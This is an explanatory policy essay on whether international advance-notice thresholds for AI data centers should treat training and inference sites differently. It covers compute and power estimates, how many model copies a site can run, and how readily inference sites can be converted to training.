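# Should advance-notice thresholds for AI data centers treat training and inference sites differently?

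## Advance notice, and what training and inference ask of a data center

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses specialized chips and the power supply, cooling and cabling they need. Companies use these sites for two kinds of work, training and inference. Training is computation that changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to its input. Inference is running a model with fixed weights to produce answers, computer code or images. For example, a company trains a chatbot for months, then runs inference each time someone asks it a question.

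Researchers have drafted several international agreements that would limit the largest AI training efforts, or at least make them more transparent. Most focus on hardware. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives the usual reason: large-scale AI development requires a lot of physical equipment, which outsiders can monitor more easily than data or algorithms. One modest obligation in such an agreement would be advance notice. A state that plans a large AI data center, or hosts a company that plans one, would have to report the site before it opens. The notification threshold is the size above which a site must be reported.

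Whether that threshold should be the same for every site is an open question. One argument for letting inference sites grow larger before they must be reported is that an operator who only runs finished models makes no new ones. But MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research points out that most chips that can run a model can also train one (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies catastrophic risks from AI). A state therefore needs some way to check an operator's claim that a site is used only for inference.

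### Who would tell whom, and when

No international agreement in force requires advance notice of AI data centers, and the diplomacy of late 2026 has not come close to producing one. President Trump rejected international regulation of AI in a September speech to the UN General Assembly (Digital Journal, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). That same week, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission issued a nonbinding call for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States and China agreed to hold talks (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), and in November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed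 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The nearest thing to a working precedent is an American export rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that licenses chip exports, allowed certain vetted companies to install advanced chips in many countries. In return, BIS required 60 days' notice before such a company moved chips between countries, and also notice of "any planned construction or installations of data centers" in a country missing from its earlier notices. Companies owed this notice to the government of the chips' country of origin, and building in a new country triggered the construction notice regardless of the site's size. The US government has since rescinded the framework behind these requirements, the AI Diffusion Rule, as CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* records.

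Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would have each state report the amount and location of its large concentrations of advanced hardware to international authorities. The draft treaty in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more detailed. It gives states 120 days to register every group of networked chips above a very low threshold, about half a million dollars' worth at 2025 prices, and has them update the register at least every 90 days. States must also give 14 days' notice before they move AI chips, and must report sizeable training runs before the runs start. Because these clauses cover chips and training runs, they would reveal a half-built data center only when someone planned to ship chips to it, two weeks ahead. A duty to report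 construction would close that gap. It has a distant precedent in the Washington Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite for their own register, and in which naval powers promised to tell one another when they replaced a capital ship.

Proposals differ on who should receive the notice. Scher and colleagues would send reports to a central technical body under a council that starts with two members, the United States and China. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer notifies either its host government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model, and the company that rents out the chips checks the notification before granting access. For a data center, the operator would most naturally notify the host government, which already handles the permits and the grid connection, and the government would then notify the other parties.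 This is an inference from how states regulate construction; none of these proposals spells it out.

Advance notice is hard to time because AI data centers can be built quickly. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database the research group compiles from satellite images and permits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses Epoch's data to put the record build time for a frontier facility at around four months and the fastest planned time for a one-gigawatt site at 12 months. If an agreement required notice six months before a facility began operating, the builder of the four-month facility would have had to report it about two months before construction started.

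The recipient of an advance notice has only documents to go on, which may include a site plan, an application for a grid connection, and orders for chips, transformers and network switches. No chips are running yet, so an inspector has no power readings, network traffic or job logs from which to work out what the site does. At that stage, any distinction between training and inference sites has to rest on what the operator promises or what the design permits.

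### One training step

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training repeats one short cycle tens or hundreds of thousands of times.

The cycle begins with a forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text through the model's layers and predict each next token. The software compares the predictions with the actual text and combines the errors into a single number, the loss. In the backward pass, the chips work back through the layers and calculate, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The resulting list of numbers, one per weight, is the gradient. As a rule of thumb, the forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per weight for each token and the backward pass takes another four, so training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference.

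A large run spreads the batch over many groups of chips. Each group has seen different text and has arrived at a different gradient, so the groups must now exchange gradients and average them. This is the heavy traffic of training. If a model has 100 billion weights and each number in the gradient takes up two bytes, the gradient comes to 200 gigabytes, and in the ordinary method every group has to share it at every step. Last comes the weight update:

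new weight = old weight − (learning rate × average gradient)

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the correction. All groups apply the same update, so they start the next step with identical weights. They also have to wait for one another, so one slow link delays the whole run.

Developers use this cycle in different ways. Pre-training runs it over trillions of tokens of general text to make a new model. Fine-tuning runs it for a shorter time on a chosen set of examples to adapt an existing model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader or a program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Scher and colleagues count all of these as training runs because they all change the weights. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify than the others because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts,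 which is inference done for the purpose of training.

### One inference request

A request starts when a user or another program sends a prompt. The chips process all the prompt's tokens in parallel in one forward pass and keep the intermediate results in memory. They then generate the answer one token at a time, adding each new token to the text and running another forward pass to get the next, until the answer is complete. They run no backward pass and compute no gradients, and the weights don't change.

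The two phases of inference strain the hardware differently. Reading the prompt keeps the arithmetic units busy. Generation is usually limited by memory speed, because the chips must fetch the model's weights again for every token. Operators therefore process many users' requests together, so that each fetch serves all of them.

Inference still needs fast links, though over shorter distances. The same 100-billion-weight model takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and an Nvidia H100, the chip most of this literature uses as a reference, has 80 gigabytes of memory. At least three H100s must therefore share the model and exchange intermediate results for every token. Separate groups of chips don't need fast links to each other, because one user's request does not depend on another's. An operator can run a hundred copies of the model on a hundred groups, in different cities if need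 be. Each group receives and sends mostly text, at a few bytes per token, and measurements of real traffic show how wide the gap in data movement between inference and training can be.

### From server to cluster

A server is a single machine that commonly holds eight AI chips. A pod is a larger group, from dozens of chips to a few hundred, with very fast links among all of them. Examples include Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which has 72 chips, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. A cluster is a set of AI chips, often many pods, networked so they can work on one job. The interconnect is the system of links that carries data between chips, servers and pods.

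A site differs from a cluster because one campus can contain several clusters that never share a job, and a cluster can span several buildings. People drafting thresholds need a more precise definition of a cluster than "can work on one job", and they have used chip count, memory or link speed.

The pod matters most for the choice of threshold, because the needs of training and inference start to differ at roughly that scale. Both need fast links inside the pod. A large training run also needs fast links between pods to exchange gradients, while text inference can mostly do without them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using this difference by connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and an outside connection wide enough for inference tokens but too narrow for gradients.

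### Counting operations

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that the chips perform in total:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilization × seconds

A chip's peak rate is the maximum speed its manufacturer quotes. For an H100 it is 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Scher and colleagues use that rate to define the H100-equivalent, a unit for comparing different chips. Utilization is the share of the peak that goes into useful work; chips lose the rest while they wait for memory, data or each other.

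A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilization performs about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Its peak rate is 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second, so its useful rate is just under 4 × 10^19, sustained for 7.78 million seconds. The largest site in Epoch AI's records was this size in September 2024. By March 2026 the largest, Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, had reached 690,000 H100-equivalents.

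Only some proposed treaties would forbid a training run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the limits in published proposals, which range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP per training run. The example cluster would pass the lowest limit in about seven hours and the highest in more than nine months.

Limits of this kind apply to a training run, while advance notice concerns a site. A builder can state the first two of the formula's four terms in advance, from the chip order, but utilization and running time depend on what the operator does later. The formula also doesn't account for purpose. If 100,000 chips spend 90 days answering users' questions, they may perform a comparable number of operations without training anything. A notification threshold for a planned site therefore has to use something like the chip count or the peak rate. Two of the proposals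 in Koopmanschap and Barten's collection limit peak rate as well as total operations. One would require a license from 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 100 H100s, and the other from 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s.

### From chips to megawatts

Power is the other number that appears early, because no one can build a large site without arranging a supply. Koopmanschap and Barten put 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt per chip, including its share of the server. The 100,000-chip example then needs about 100 megawatts for its computing equipment, plus power for cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies the equipment's power by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for others. The whole site would therefore peak at 120 to 140 megawatts.

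The conversion is rough and changes over time. In January 2026 the world's stock of AI chips passed 15 million H100-equivalents and needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). That is closer to 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, presumably because newer chips do more work per watt. A threshold in megawatts would therefore let more computing go unreported with each generation of chips, unless the parties kept lowering it. Capacity also overstates use, because the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers draw on average 60 to 80% of what their supply could deliver.

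Ten megawatts is also about the size of the smallest data center that outsiders can reliably find in satellite images, mainly by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten base this estimate on a single study, in which an automated classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed every one below it, though only four sites in the sample were that small. They add that a state trying to hide a data center might be able to conceal a considerably larger one. If the parties set a notification threshold well under 10 megawatts, they would largely have to trust one another to report the smaller sites.

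### Three possible rules

The simplest rule is one threshold for all sites. States would report every planned AI data center above, say, 10,000 H100-equivalents, and nobody would have to establish what the chips were for. The drawback is a long list of reports on sites that will only serve users.

A threshold set by declared use would shorten the list of sites that must be reported. An operator might have to report a site declared for training at 10,000 H100-equivalents and one declared for inference only at 50,000 (the figures are illustrative). The rule would then depend on a declaration that the operator makes before any chips are running to check it against, and that a later change of use could make false.

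The last option is to base the threshold on what the site can physically do. The parties would disregard its stated purpose and look at which chips the design uses, how many are in one cluster, and how fast the links between pods are. Scher and Thiergart want verifiers to concentrate on facilities that could support a large training run and set aside the rest. Their test is meant for sites that inspectors can enter, so applying it to drawings and purchase orders goes beyond their proposal. Under such a rule, a site made up of 128-chip pods could qualify for the higher threshold as long as the connections between pods remained low-bandwidth.

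## Which risks the notice is meant to reveal

The choice among these rules depends on what the parties to an agreement want advance notice to reveal. They may fear that someone will train a more dangerous model, or fear what large numbers of existing models could do. They may also want to know how much computing power each state is building up. An inference site matters little for the first concern unless it is later used for training, but it matters a good deal for the other two.

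### The case for a higher inference threshold

Large pre-training runs have been the main source of new AI capabilities, and regulators have treated their size as a warning sign. Under the EU AI Act, for example, they presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defends this measure on practical grounds. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, outsiders may be able to check it without seeing trade secrets, and only the best-funded companies reach the threshold.

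Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training for similar reasons. Its size is sometimes a proxy for risk, much existing policy uses it, and it gives them a clear way to sort verification methods. Pre-training also tends to need the most computing power, which makes it easier to monitor. But they call it "a highly imperfect proxy for risk" and expect substantial danger to come from inference on existing models, or from post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training. The proxy also weakens as algorithms improve. They cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

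The case also rests on the burden of reporting, because every notice takes up officials' time, both in the host country and abroad. If inference sites greatly outnumber training sites, officials could miss the few notices that matter among all those from inference sites. Erben and colleagues make a comparable argument about models. They would raise the EU threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, because the present one would cover more models than regulators can usefully examine.

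However, a notice about a building takes much less work than an evaluation of a model, and the number of large sites is limited. The world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 could have filled at most 1,500 sites of 10,000 each, or 300 of 50,000. The true numbers must be well below that, because the largest campuses hold hundreds of thousands. These maximums are rising fast, because computing capacity is growing by a factor of 3.4 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

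A notice also reveals information that a company or government may want to keep private. Anthropic buys computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its competitors. In its stock-market prospectus, it warns that these suppliers may learn about its compute requirements and use the knowledge in their own strategies (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A company with that worry is unlikely to welcome a report to foreign governments. Military data centers are even more sensitive, because a rival state would learn their location and size from the notice. Scher and Thiergart list privacy and security concerns among the drawbacks of monitoring, but they expect the risks from dangerous AI activities to outweigh these drawbacks in most cases.

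These costs are about the same for training and inference sites. They justify a higher threshold for inference only if a notice about an inference site is less useful to the states that receive it.

### More computation for each answer

Developers can improve a model's results without changing its weights by using more computation for each answer, which is called inference-time scaling. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best one.

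Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in 100 independent attempts, and a program can recognize a correct solution. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then

1 − 0.99^n

which comes to 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500. For problems like this, a larger inference site makes the same model more capable in practice. The gain shrinks if nobody can cheaply check the answers, or if the model keeps making the same mistake.

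Erben and colleagues list this use of inference among the reasons pre-training compute has become a weaker guide to what AI systems can do. Two states might have identical models, trained with the same amount of compute, and still differ greatly in the problems they can solve. Notices that cover only training sites would not reveal that difference.

### How many copies one site can run

Inference capacity also limits how many copies of a model can work at once. A recent benchmark, AA-AgentPerf, allows a rough estimate of that number. According to Nvidia, it replays recorded coding sessions in which a model alternates between reasoning and using software tools, and counts how many such agents a system can serve simultaneously at an acceptable speed. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026) reports that in the June 2026 results, one Nvidia GB300 chip running DeepSeek V4 Pro served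 57.5 agents at 20 tokens per second each.

Take a site of 50,000 H100-equivalents, the size at which the illustrative rule above would first require notice of an inference site. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates the GB200 at 2.53 H100-equivalents and groups the newer GB300 with it. The estimate is then

copies = (50,000 ÷ 2.53) × 57.5 ≈ 1.1 million

Epoch AI's work on the compute crunch provides a cross-check. It includes a model of inference speed calibrated on 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight model. For the similar Kimi K2.6, Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 GB200s generates about 400,000 tokens per second when each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The example site would have room for about 270 racks, enough to run 3 million copies at 35 tokens per second each. With 128,000 tokens of input, Epoch AI estimates that worldwide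 output falls to a fortieth, which would leave the site with about 80,000 copies.

The number of copies is therefore between 80,000 and 3 million, depending mostly on how much text each copy must keep in memory. The leading companies' own models may need more hardware per copy than these two models. For comparison, *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the likely number of human-level AI workers, estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers are behind current AI progress.

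A copy is not equal to a human researcher. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI had the hardware to run tens of millions of "digital workers", but only on a narrow set of tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the range of tasks is the part of the estimate most likely to be out of date.

The H100-equivalent is a poor unit for counting copies because it reflects arithmetic speed but not memory speed. On Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt of GB200s contains about 1.8 times as many H100-equivalents as a megawatt of the older H100s or H200s. Nvidia's *NVIDIA Blackwell Leads on First Agentic AI Infrastructure Benchmark* reports that a megawatt of GB300s can run up to 20 times as many agents as a megawatt of H200s, which works out to up to roughly ten times as many copies per H100-equivalent. Nvidia measured up to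 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt for its next system, Vera Rubin, at the demanding speed of 160 tokens per second per user. Nvidia's figures are a vendor's best cases, but a fixed threshold in H100-equivalents would still allow more copies to run below it with each generation of chips, much as one in megawatts would.

### When the copies do AI research

Copies of a model matter more if they can do AI research, because their work can then lead to stronger models. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. It used eight open-ended problems from AI development, such as selecting pre-training data, and 24 human experts, with at least two for each problem. Each person or model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments on a single H100 for up to 40 hours.

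The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Progress looks slower in the final scores, which have doubled every 14.6 months. The problems had quick, checkable feedback, which much real research lacks.

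*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment with five parallel copies of an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents shared a forum and a leaderboard while they searched for training methods that would reduce a fault, such as deception, in a small open model. For seven of the ten faults in the study, the paper also compares the agents' methods with 30 ideas collected from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in inference, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher.

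The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not test and refine their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. But those attempts are a fair illustration of what inference capacity makes possible.

Both studies also involved training, but on a tiny scale. Forty hours on one H100 is at most 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, about 7,000 times less than the lowest proposed limit on a training run. Chen and colleagues allowed each method about 30 minutes on one H200. An agreement that limited only large training runs would not restrict this kind of research.

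The need for experiments also keeps an inference site from being an AI laboratory in its own right. At 57.5 agents per chip, a million agents fit on about 17,000 GB300s. If each agent needed its own H100 for experiments, as in *TasteVal*, the experiments would take a million H100s. Similarly, in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, a leading company devotes 35% of its computing power to experiments in 2027, and by the end of that year can run a million copies of a superintelligent model on 6%. A site that did only inference would thus contribute less to AI research than one would expect from the number of copies it runs, except in areas such as mathematics where researchers need few experiments.

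Cyber operations depend much less on experiments of this kind. Each copy of a model can search a different program for flaws without waiting for the others, so adding inference capacity fairly directly increases the number of programs searched. If the parties are worried about AI-run hacking, they have good reason to want notice of a large inference site even if nobody trains a model there.

### Work that belongs to both categories

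A threshold that depends on use also assumes that training and inference are separate activities. Erben and colleagues describe the boundary between training and deployment as "rapidly dissolving". One of their examples is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move by searching through possible continuations, and only about 10^11 FLOP to train on that move. More than 99% of the computation was therefore inference, done solely to produce training examples.

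Erben and colleagues count a computation toward a model's training total if it directly updates the model's weights or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's search counts because it produced games tailored to the program's ability at that moment. Reinforcement learning for language models often works the same way.

The test is awkward to apply to data centers, because an operator could generate the games at a huge site and update the weights at a small one. Between updates, the huge site would run a model with fixed weights, so by a narrow definition it would do only inference. The test also has a gap, because Erben and colleagues would generally not count the compute used to make synthetic data (text or other material that a model generates for training) if other developers could reuse the data. A site could spend all its time producing such data and still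 fall outside their count.

Existing rules also offer no dependable way to check. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 technical mechanisms and finds that governments in the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures. Software can distinguish AI training from other workloads with 95% accuracy when operators cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Ansari therefore rates the method as deployable now only in cooperative settings.

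### How developers divide their computing power

The blurred boundary might not matter much if companies did research and served customers at separate sites. There is little public data on individual sites, but there are figures for how companies divide their total computing power. OpenAI split its computing power roughly equally between serving users and research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research and development had taken the larger share in 2024. Anthropic still spent most of its compute budget on research and training in 2025, Epoch AI estimates.

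Final training runs make up only part of the research share. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research. So a state that asked only about planned frontier training runs could miss most of a lab's research hardware.

"Inference" in these accounts also covers only serving customers, while running models for research counts as research. An agreement would use the term more broadly, so a company could fill a site with copies of an unreleased model doing AI research and truthfully declare the site for inference. Companies have a strong incentive to use models this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI.

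The five leading developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly two-fifths of the world's stock, based on Epoch AI's median estimates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI computing probably goes to other purposes. This supports the worry that notices would produce long lists of harmless sites. Some of the inference hardware is also outside the developers' control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run other companies' models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI notes that the developer may be unable to reassign those chips to research. A notice that named the operator and the main customer would help other states distinguish these sites from a laboratory's own.

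### What the agreement limits

If the agreement limits deployment, for example by restricting how widely anyone may run a certain class of model, it mainly concerns inference sites, and a higher threshold for them would be a mistake. By the AgentPerf figure, even a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents could run more than 200,000 agents. The parties might reasonably set the inference threshold below the training threshold and express it in model copies or in tokens per second.

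Notice of large sites would still not be enough. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone can run a small model on a laptop, so no threshold for data centers would contain a dangerous small model if it were freely available. For models whose weights are still secret, they suggest keeping the weights in a few secure locations and monitoring those closely. The parties would then need to know which model a site will host as well as how many chips it has.

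An agreement that limits total capacity should use a single threshold, because every chip counts toward the total whatever it runs. With a separate inference threshold of 50,000 H100-equivalents, a state could build ten inference sites of 49,000 each and report none. Total capacity is also what early notice reveals best. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer planning infrastructure three to 12 months before training knows the maximum computing power it will have but has only a rough idea of the model. They say the developer settles the final configuration between a few days and two weeks before training starts.

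The case for a higher inference threshold is strongest if the agreement limits only large training runs. The other parties would then be concerned about a site that serves users, whatever its size, only because the operator might use it for training. If its chips and network could support a training run, an unreported site of just under 50,000 H100-equivalents, half the size of the earlier example cluster, would pass the lowest proposed limit in about 14 hours and 10^26 FLOP in about two months.

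## What it takes to turn an inference site into a training site

Whether an operator could use an inference site for training depends on what equipment the site already has and how quickly the operator could add the rest. Suppose an agreement requires six months' notice of a new training site. If an operator can convert an unreported inference site in less than six months, other states get less warning than the agreement requires, or none.

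A site with general-purpose chips and a fast network throughout needs only different software, so its operator can convert it to training within hours. If the pods (groups of connected chips) have no fast links to each other, the operator has to install switches and cables, which probably takes a few months. A site filled with specialized inference chips might need new chips, although several chips now sold for inference can also train models.

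### Switching by software

In a general-purpose cluster, a program called a scheduler assigns jobs to chips. It can move a group of chips from inference to training without anyone having to touch the hardware. The scheduler stops sending the chips users' requests and lets them finish the answers in progress. It then shuts down the serving software, loads the training program and the latest saved copy of the model, and starts the run.

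The Chinese company DeepSeek has switched servers from inference to training daily. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the company's 2025 description of its serving system, which ran on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. DeepSeek ran inference on all the system's servers at peak hours during the day and moved some of them to research and training overnight, when users sent few requests.

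Even part-time training can use a large amount of compute. If half the chips at the illustrative site of 50,000 H100-equivalents trained a model for eight hours a night at 40% utilization, they would pass 10^24 FLOP, the lowest proposed limit on a training run, on the fourth night, and 10^26 FLOP in just under a year.

American companies also pool their chips. Forlini reports that Anthropic has spent years building software, which its prospectus calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", to distribute its workloads among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. A company with such software can change the split between research and serving customers without building anything, though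 the prospectus doesn't show that any particular site alternates between the two.

Microsoft says it designs its Fairwater data centers to switch between training and other workloads. The sites, in Wisconsin and near Atlanta, are among the largest in the world, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the Atlanta site holds 769,000 H100-equivalents and cost $24.1 billion. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the design suits training frontier models but is also "built with fungibility in mind", so that the company can reassign chips as demand changes. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called Fairwater part of "a fungible fleet: infra that can serve any workload, anywhere" (quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Launches 'World's First AI Superfactory'*). This flexibility makes commercial sense because leaving chips idle at a site this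 expensive wastes money. If Microsoft had to declare Fairwater as either a training site or an inference site, the declaration would soon be inaccurate.

A site can also change use when another company takes it over. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, built the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis and used it to train its Grok models. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic leased the entire site in May 2026, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts, and was to receive the capacity within the month. Anthropic wanted it mainly to serve paying subscribers. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports Musk's explanation that his company "had already moved training to Colossus 2", a newer site.

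That change went from training to inference, but little would prevent the reverse. The press release in 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAI's First Memphis Data Center* still describes Colossus 1 as equipment for training, fine-tuning and inference. Musk also reserved a right to reclaim the chips, in a post quoted on Simon Willison's weblog. Either side can cancel the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus as cited in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. SpaceX could therefore have the site back, ready for training, in half the six months assumed above.

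Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* explains the lease differently, saying that Colossus 1's mix of chip types made it a poor place to train Grok. In synchronized training, faster chips wait for slower ones, while separate copies of a model can serve users from different chips without waiting. This does slow training, but an operator can avoid much of the delay by training on one type of chip at a time. Musk's remark about having moved training implies that xAI did train models at Colossus 1.

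### Chips, memory and storage

Many sites that operators describe as inference sites contain the same chips as training sites. Converge Digest, a networking trade publication, reports that Microsoft is installing more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips for inference. The chips come in GB300 NVL72 racks, which are from the same family as the racks at Fairwater. By Epoch AI's conversion rate, 100,000 of these chips are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. An operator who wanted to train on them would not need to replace any chips or add links inside the pods.

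Training needs more memory per weight than inference. In a common method, the chips store about 16 bytes for each weight: the weight itself, its gradient, a more precise copy of the weight, and two running averages used to calculate the updates. The earlier example model of 100 billion weights therefore takes up 1.6 terabytes, eight times as much as in inference, and needs at least 20 H100s instead of three. Training also needs memory for the intermediate results of the forward pass. But a site with tens of thousands of chips has far more memory than this, and the training software can spread the data across as many chips as needed. Inference sites also need plenty of memory for the conversations in progress.

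Storage is the easiest layer to convert. A training run has to read its data and regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the running averages, so that it can resume after a failure. Ten trillion tokens of text, at four bytes each, take up 40 terabytes, which is a modest amount for a data center. DeepSeek's *open infra index* describes a single file system that holds training data, checkpoints and the stored intermediate results of inference. In a test on 180 servers, the file system read 6.6 terabytes per second, fast enough to load a checkpoint of the 100-billion-weight model in well under a second.

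Video and images take up much more storage than text. Google advertises storage access ten times faster for its newest training chip than for the previous generation, and mentions datasets of a hundred petabytes, 2,500 times the size of the text example. An inference site might not have that much storage, but its operator could add ordinary storage servers without moving the AI chips.

### Power and cooling

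A chip produces roughly the same heat at full load whether it is used for training or inference, so an inference site can usually cool a training run. Fairwater's racks draw about 140 kilowatts each and need liquid cooling, and similar racks that Microsoft installs for inference do too. The cooling system therefore indicates the type of chip and how tightly the operator has packed the racks, but not whether the chips are used for training or inference.

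Training and inference differ more in their pattern of power use than in the amount. Demand at an inference site is steadier because users' requests arrive at scattered times. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same moment and then pause together to exchange gradients, so the whole site's demand can rise and fall within seconds. Swings of tens or hundreds of megawatts can disturb the electricity grid, and an inference site may have no equipment to smooth them.

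Microsoft and its partners developed three remedies for Fairwater: software that gives the chips extra work during lulls, chips that enforce limits on their own power, and on-site energy storage. The operator of an inference site could adopt the first remedy, and probably the second, without construction, but would waste some electricity or run the chips more slowly. Batteries would take longer to order and install, though an operator in a hurry could do without them.

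A lack of backup generators on a site's plans does not show that the site is only for training, and having them would not prevent an inference site from training. Inference sites have more need for backup power, because customers notice an outage immediately, whereas a training run can restart from its last checkpoint. But Fairwater Atlanta has neither on-site generators nor battery backup for its AI chips, because Microsoft chose a location with a very reliable grid. Microsoft expects power to be available there 99.99% of the time, which allows for about 53 minutes of outage a year, and considers that good enough for every kind of AI work.

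### The network between pods

The network between pods is the only layer where an inference site may lack something essential for training, because large training runs must exchange gradients across the whole cluster. At Fairwater, Microsoft gives each chip an 800-gigabit-per-second connection to a network with two tiers of switches, which lets hundreds of thousands of chips work as one machine. A site that runs many separate copies of a model could avoid most of the cost of such a network.

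Some inference sites will have a substantial network anyway. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Operators can serve such a model efficiently by placing the experts on different servers, but the servers must then exchange data for every token. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system that served a DeepSeek model from 12 servers with eight H100 chips each. It produced up to five times the output of a simpler way of dividing the model among the same chips. That gain gives operators a commercial reason to install fast links between servers. A group of 96 chips is still far smaller than a cluster of 50,000, so the operator of such a site would have to extend the existing network.

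To add a full network, the operator has to fit network cards to any servers that lack fast enough ones, find space and power for the switches, run optical cables between them, and test the links. A site of 50,000 H100-equivalents holds about 20,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. A network like Fairwater's would need around 20,000 links from the chips to the lower tier of switches, and about as many again to the upper tier if every chip is to communicate at full speed. The building's layout may also be a constraint. Microsoft put Fairwater's racks on two floors to keep the cables short, and an operator converting a building with widely spaced racks would have to accept longer cables and some loss of performance.

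Operators have published no figures for such a conversion, but new construction gives a rough upper bound. SpaceX's AI division built Colossus 1 in 122 days and later doubled it to 200,000 chips, according to Glitchwire's *SpaceX and Anthropic sign compute agreement*. The initial build included about 100,000 chips and their network, power and cooling. A conversion would involve only the network, so a well-organized operator with the parts in hand could probably finish it faster. Delivery of the switches and optical equipment could take longer than installation.

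The cost of converting a site is unlikely to deter a government or a large company. Epoch AI's estimate for Fairwater Atlanta works out to about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, or roughly $1.6 billion for a site with 50,000. If the network accounted for a tenth of that (an assumption for illustration), conversion would cost around $160 million.

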